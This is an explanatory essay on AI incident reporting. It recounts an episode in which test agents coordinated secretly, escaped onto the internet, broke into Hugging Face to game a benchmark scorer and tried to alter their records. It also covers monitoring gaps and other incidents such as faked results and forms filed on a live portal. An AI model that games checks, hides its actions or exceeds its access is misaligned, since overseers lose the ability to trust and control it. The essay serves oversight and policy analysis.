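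Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone knew who was behind it, and this openness helped to solve the case. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and they found login details for Hugging Face in the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because it had found the same details in its own investigation. Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

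OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found out and told the public the day after. It published its technical report about five weeks later, on August 26. It also added dated updates to its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026). Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure if a company makes them openly, because readers can then see what the company knew and when.

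### Late detection and knowledge that went nowhere

From July 11 to July 20, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing to Hugging Face, so it could not have told anybody, however open its policy. The fault lay in its monitoring, which was closer for its customers than for its own most dangerous tests. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

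Some people at OpenAI did know about the earlier incidents. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to the same set of cyber tests that later led to the Hugging Face incident, and found the agents using the message board. The on-call team advised that the tests did not have to stop.

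On July 5, after the software store had broken down, investigators found that an intruder had taken full control of it. They shut the store down and cancelled the agents' access. The next day they told JFrog about the flaw, which is ordinary coordinated disclosure. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's staff fixed the hole in the software but did not deal with the agents that had found it. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why the agents' cooperation mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

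The failure resembles the one at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, where one department understood the stuck valve and another controlled the operators' instructions. The published record contains no evidence that a powerful person at OpenAI wanted to protect the mistake, so it looks like an ordinary error in Kantrowitz's sense. But stopping the tests would have delayed research that OpenAI wanted done, and nobody has published the on-call team's reasons for letting the tests continue.

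OpenAI also kept this knowledge from people outside the company. It saw agents break out onto the internet in May, but the public learned of this on August 5, when its staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Agents also used exposed login details belonging to Hugging Face users in May, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. If OpenAI had warned in June that its agents were getting out, Hugging Face and similar companies might have checked their logs sooner. The warning would have embarrassed OpenAI somewhat and helped its competitors very little.

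The incident partly supports Kokotajlo. Only a small number of people at OpenAI used the internal model, and the company's leaders misjudged how well they controlled it. But the evidence never reached the people who would have weighed it, so staff had not considered it and concluded that the model was safe. Ten thousand outside researchers with access to the model would not have seen OpenAI's internal alerts either.

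### The outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the study and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

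According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI let the researchers read the agents' logs only in its San Francisco offices. It first invited them for two days from July 29, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They stayed until ten at night. OpenAI eventually gave them more than a thousand transcripts, many extremely long, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

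OpenAI also chose the period in scope. Greenblatt (2026) gives it as July 7 to July 13, while the web version from Wijk and colleagues gives June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the behaviour in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. METR stated that OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. The researchers therefore could not examine why the early warnings had no effect, which is the most important question for judging whether the laboratory can correct its mistakes.

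Within those limits, the outside researchers found that the agents took about four hours to find a way to produce an answer to any of the test's problems. Most of the agents' later effort went into getting the automatic scorer to accept those answers as honest work. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer operated, and some of them tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI, by contrast, had said in July that its models were only trying to solve the test, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

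The researchers also showed that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents coordinated the work of others. Hundreds of agents that cooperate to hide their cheating are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on logs to supervise them than a single cheating model, which is a familiar problem in AI research. OpenAI's report alone would have given the public a milder picture of the incident, since it covered the full two months in less depth.

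The researchers could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they searched them using AI models, some of which were similar to the models under investigation. Wijk said this AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own account of what they were doing. Cotra said the team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until its last day in the building.

The terms were restrictive, but the result compares well with the physicists' study of directed-energy weapons. That study took seven months to clear for release, while METR published about two weeks after its last visit. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR had narrower access than the physicists but could publish nearly everything it learned, while they could publish only part.

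METR took no money from OpenAI for the work, but it depends on OpenAI and its competitors for access. It acknowledges in a footnote to the report that its work requires "strong working relationships with companies". A company that disliked a report could choose not to invite METR again, whereas the NTSB does not need an airline's goodwill to examine a crash.

### What nobody outside can yet answer

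The largest gap is the lack of a published independent study of the takeover of OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI has described in its own report. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, as saying that the takeover was probably more important than the Hugging Face break-in for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

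OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that laboratories can use the test's standard instructions or write their own, and that OpenAI did not answer when she asked about this. The wording matters because OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to giving the agents a great deal of time to attempt tasks that may have been impossible. Without the instructions, other laboratories cannot tell whether their own tests would produce the same result. Publishing them could help laboratories prevent accidents, and it is hard to see how it would help a criminal.

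Nobody outside OpenAI has shown how training produced the behaviour either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Investigators could then test whether the same agents would do something worse in other conditions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

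Other laboratories have had similar problems. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping their test environments, faking results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, so they were willing to share embarrassing facts with a selected outsider. The report came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages, so the industry had a public warning about this kind of behaviour before the attack.

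Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed smaller control incidents, and the number of others is unknown. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such events voluntarily. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but it covers many kinds of harm and includes only events that somebody has made public. As with pilots' reports to NASA, a higher count may reflect more incidents or more reporting.

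OpenAI has since given METR deeper access. In October 2026 CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on METR's trial of how well the company monitors its own agents. METR estimated that between 75 and 94 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

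## Reporting and sharing arrangements for AI: how they are designed

METR could test OpenAI's monitoring only because OpenAI gave it access. The public has likewise learned of recent AI control incidents because a company, its victim or an outside evaluator chose to disclose them. California and the European Union already had reporting laws, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that these laws have important gaps. In October, US officials published voluntary guidance and demanded immediate disclosure, and Singapore's prime minister proposed an international trial. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body.

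US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for the systems they used to call "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on September 29, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### An agent on the wrong website

Suppose a company tests an agent by telling it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice page fails to load, so the agent finds the real portal and submits the form there. No official acts on the form, and it harms nobody. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar case in which one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

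California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would probably not require a report about the agent on the portal. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident", which usually means a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent has done none of this. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold.

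New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It targets similar catastrophic harms, so it would probably not cover the agent either. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if their general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A stray form does not meet this definition. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack.

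The voluntary American guidance sets a much lower threshold. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on October 16 by the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), asks companies to report control incidents even if they affect nobody outside the company. To count as a control incident, an AI agent's actions must be significant and uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. An agent that obeys a hacker's hidden commands therefore does not qualify. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

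The agent on the portal left its assigned task, so the company should treat the action as a control incident if it considers it significant. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so companies have wide discretion to decide that an embarrassing event was minor. If a network filter had blocked the form at the last moment, the event would have been a near miss.

According to a summary in National Law Review, the agencies would then like the company to tell the portal's owner and share the timeline and transcripts with the owner's technical staff. After making any reports the law requires, the company should voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and the NSA what the agent did and why. It should also pause similar agents and, before restarting them, check that its repaired controls would have caught the incident.

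The White House would want to hear about AI incidents immediately. On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force said that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty, but it did not explain how it would check compliance or punish a company that stayed silent, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Clayton also demanded full transparency towards the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Few companies would want to ignore such powerful officials, even though they have stated no penalty so far. The task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days from its creation to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar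 Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That puts the deadline in early February 2027.

Singapore's proposal would probably include the agent as well, but no country would have to report it. On October 28 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries start with a small pilot, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. They would agree on common categories of incident and on what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong took aviation as his model and wanted to include failures that harm nobody. He also pointed out that most safety information comes from developers, although governments and businesses that use AI see failures too.

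### What the companies share among themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's slides for the NIST workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish this continuous exchange from incident reporting, which they define as a formal notification to a government body. A member could therefore warn other members about the portal without telling its owner or any government. The warning would help other laboratories fix their tests, but nobody outside the group could check whether they had.

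The planned standards body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies want to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety promises and help developers test models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The founders have not decided whether it should also assess models itself. They have announced no rule that would cover the agent on the portal.

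Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and took FINRA, the American body that polices stockbrokers, as their model. But brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, and a federal regulator supervises it. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The nuclear institute, by contrast, has every American operator as a member and the backing of a government regulator.

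| Arrangement | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Protection for the reporter | Independent inquiry | Who else learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Public records law does not apply to reports, and some employees have protection | Not required | The public, through a yearly anonymised summary |
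| New York, RAISE Act | Similar harms, from 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | General state whistleblower law | Not required | The public, through a yearly state report |
| EU rules | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU whistleblower directive | Not required | No routine sharing with other developers |
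| US voluntary practices | Control incident or near miss | None binding | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | None in law | Advised | Other firms in the supply chain, and sometimes the public |
| White House task force | Any incident involving a company's model | Immediately | Federal officials and those affected | None announced | Under consideration | The public, if companies do as Clayton asks |
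| Singapore's pilot | Serious incidents and near misses | Not set | Participants | Not set | Not set | Participants |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | None | Other members | Agreement between members | None | Members only |
| SAFA | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | It may test models | Not announced |

### Where the threshold goes and when the clock starts

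The binding laws require reports only of serious harm or something close to it, while the arrangements that include near misses are voluntary. A high threshold limits the number of trivial reports officials have to handle. But a harmless visit to a government portal may have the same cause as a damaging one, and investigating the harmless visit is a less harmful way to learn about that cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A legislature could therefore require reports of serious incidents and keep a voluntary channel for the rest.

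*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model does not endanger the country. Anything that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovery. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not reach outside websites during tests, the visit to the portal would be an incident even though it did no harm.

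I like this rule because it holds a company accountable for its own claims. But it also rewards vagueness, because a company that promises little has little to report. An official would therefore have to reject cases that claimed too little. The proposal requires the case only before public release, so a prototype that a company never meant to release could be exempt.

The effect of each of these deadlines also depends on when it starts. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer, and the police criticised the delay. A company could meet a 15-day limit that runs from discovery even though the people affected had waited more than two months. A better rule would also require companies to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals and report when the event happened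 and when they found it.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara makes seven recommendations to legislators and regulators:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it.
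5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the agent on the portal under mandatory reporting. Together they would also produce a great many reports, since companies run huge numbers of tests. NASA's aviation analysts have struggled with the volume of reports written by people, and software can write them much faster. Regulators would probably need to let companies group similar near misses and report only new or worsening patterns individually.

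Independent investigations would fill the largest gap in the existing rules. EU law does not require an outside inquiry after an incident. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence could have examined how OpenAI handled its early warnings, which METR could not do. But few governments have staff qualified for this work, and many qualified people have worked for the laboratories or depend on them for access.

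Tracing an AI agent to the company that operates it matters because a portal's owner may see only an odd form from an unfamiliar address. If the owner can't identify the company, they must wait for it to notice the problem and disclose it. A visible identifier would help with honest companies' agents, but an agent trying to hide its activity might remove it, so companies would also need records that agents cannot alter.

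According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop described a tension between saving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans further guidance on such evidence but has set no deadline.

Without Kara's last recommendation, a law would require companies to report incidents but not to fix their causes, which could lead to a failure like the FAA's over the helicopter route near Reagan airport.

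### When a candid report becomes evidence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same facts. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write a vague report or to avoid looking closely at the cause.

Frances Green, writing in National Law Review, notes that the federal practices do not mention legal privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. She suggests that companies put investigations under lawyers' direction, where appropriate, to preserve it. This is sensible for an individual company, but it discourages sharing within the industry, because a company that shows a privileged report to its competitors may lose the privilege. Green also expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company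 behaved reasonably, so ignoring them would carry a legal risk too.

A safe harbour could protect companies that report failures early. But if it covered every reported failure, it would also protect negligent companies. A careless laboratory could report each escape, receive immunity and run the same test again.

A narrower arrangement could draw on aviation's rules since 1979. A regulator would not use the report itself against the company but could use the same facts if it found them elsewhere. A company would lose this protection if it reported late, hid information or repeated a failure it already knew about. People harmed by an agent could still sue and obtain the original logs. Kara's recommendation on preserving data therefore matters for the safe harbour, because a ban on using the report would be unfair to victims if no other evidence survived.

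The California working group on AI recommended a different safe harbour, which would protect outsiders who test a company's models (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It would encourage independent checks without excusing the developer for any problems the testers found.

### Reports that go to security agencies

The NSA helped write the voluntary practices and is one of the two bodies that would receive reports under them. NSA (2026) describes the guidance as particularly important for defenders of national security systems. The White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing its reporting process. These officials understand cyberattacks and can respond quickly, but their organisations routinely classify information.

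Officials could not classify a company's own copy of its report. They could more easily classify their own analysis of many reports, because American rules let them classify information about weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. That analysis might show that agents from four companies had escaped in the same way, which is what a fifth company most needs to know. Officials are not known to have classified such an analysis. Congress could reduce the risk that they will by having NIST receive the reports first and publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date, omitting only the details of unrepaired weaknesses.

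The choice of recipients might also discourage reporting. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), helps lead the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The FTC can take companies to court over unfair practices. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that the government should be able to verify companies' claims and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Somebody should do both, but pilots' distrust of the FAA suggests that a separate office should collect reports of near misses.

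### Protection for employees

A safe harbour protects a company from the government, but an employee who reports a problem usually needs protection from the company, and a law can easily provide one without the other. If a firm could gain immunity by reporting first, its managers would also have a reason to keep an engineer's complaint internal until their own report was ready.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protection three months before SB 53 became law. The Act bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

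This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees an agent submit a form to a live portal may not be covered. Even a safety specialist might struggle to argue that the form posed a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law would help if the employee reasonably believed that the company had broken some other law, but many near misses worth reporting involve nothing illegal.

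New York's general law also protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in one respect, because it covers contractors as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. But if an incident was harmless and the Act did not require the company to report it, a person who reports it may again have no breach to cite.

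These laws would have done little for someone like Roy Woodruff at Livermore, who objected to forecasts he considered too optimistic. An AI researcher who thinks managers have overstated a model's safety may likewise have no accident or breach to report. A better rule would protect any worker, including a contractor, who reports a safety concern in good faith to a designated public office, whether or not it involves a crime. The office could keep commercial secrets confidential, so workers would not have to choose between staying silent and going to the press.

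### Why competitors worry about antitrust law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. Companies that discuss safety with each other may therefore worry that a regulator will accuse them of running a cartel, especially if they agree to slow down.

Arrangements for sharing information about AI have a helpful precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. This guidance described how the two agencies would enforce the law and did not bind private plaintiffs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies' exchange of certain threat information and defensive measures from antitrust law. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, guidance, safe harbours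 and exemptions should not be treated as interchangeable, because each gives a different degree of protection.

The same analysis finds current and former antitrust officials sceptical about a special antitrust exemption for AI. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and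 attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

The cybersecurity precedent clearly covers a description of how the agent reached the portal. Each company could use the description to fix its own tests and would still decide for itself what to build. An agreement to delay the next model by six months is much closer to a restriction on output. Companies that want certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. This seems enough for ordinary incident reports, but a joint slowdown would probably need a law.

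### What rivals may be better off not knowing

Antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to exchange details of unreleased products or launch dates. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a separate reason for caution about sharing information. It used game theory to study teams racing to build the first transformative AI, and found that knowing more about each other's capabilities could make them less careful.

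In their model each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. With two teams, one team's expected payoff is

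*s* × P(it wins) + (1 − *e*) × *s*′ × P(its rival wins),

where *s*′ is the rival's level of safety.

Suppose *e* = 1, so that losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster, and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.4. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so A chooses 0.8, wins, and runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

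If both capabilities are public, B can see that it is close behind A. B gains nothing from A's success, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win, which would raise its score to nearly 1.4. A can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to 80 per cent. If B's capability were only 0.6, the same knowledge would make the race safer, because A would see that it could take full precautions and still win.

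| What the teams know | Risk with 1.6 against 1.4 | Risk with 1.6 against 0.6 | Average risk over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 0% | 42% |

The result depends heavily on the rule that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a team's score and *k*′ its rival's, the team wins with probability

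exp(*mk*) / [exp(*mk*) + exp(*mk*′)],

where a larger *m* makes the race more decisive. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. In the less decisive race, a team that cuts its safety by 0.2 gains only a few percentage points, which is rarely worth the added danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, states directly that the result of Armstrong and colleagues holds only under that condition.

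In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading laboratories regularly publish their capabilities and still invest in safety, which the older model does not predict. They also warn readers not to trust any single model too much, including their own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the psychology behind the older model. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. Their unsafe choices reflected fear of falling behind and their opponent's behaviour, as well as their attitude to risk. But the volunteers risked only their own payoffs, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models hurts everyone.

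Secrecy looks worse in newer models, where firms can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms can stop permanently, and its rival learns of this after a delay. If the delay is too long, neither firm gains enough from stopping first, and both may race until disaster. Shortening the delay enough fixes this, but at moderate levels of trust a smaller reduction can do harm, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

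Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. They find that firms struggle to sustain a slower pace when new capabilities stay hidden for a while. If two firms agree to advance at half their maximum speed and one secretly goes at full speed for six months before the other finds out, it gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. If the other firm found out after one month, the lead would be only two weeks.

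A company can share what went wrong with the agent on the portal without revealing much about how close its next model is to a competitor's. It should usually withhold training methods, weights and detailed scores of unreleased models from rivals. But if two companies agree to slow down, somebody must check their internal models. An outside inspector could examine both companies and announce whether each had kept to the agreed limit without revealing the gap between them. Competitors will still learn something from reports of serious incidents, such as what agents can do if hundreds of them broke into another company. Preventing a repeat should usually outweigh the small advantage that rivals gain.
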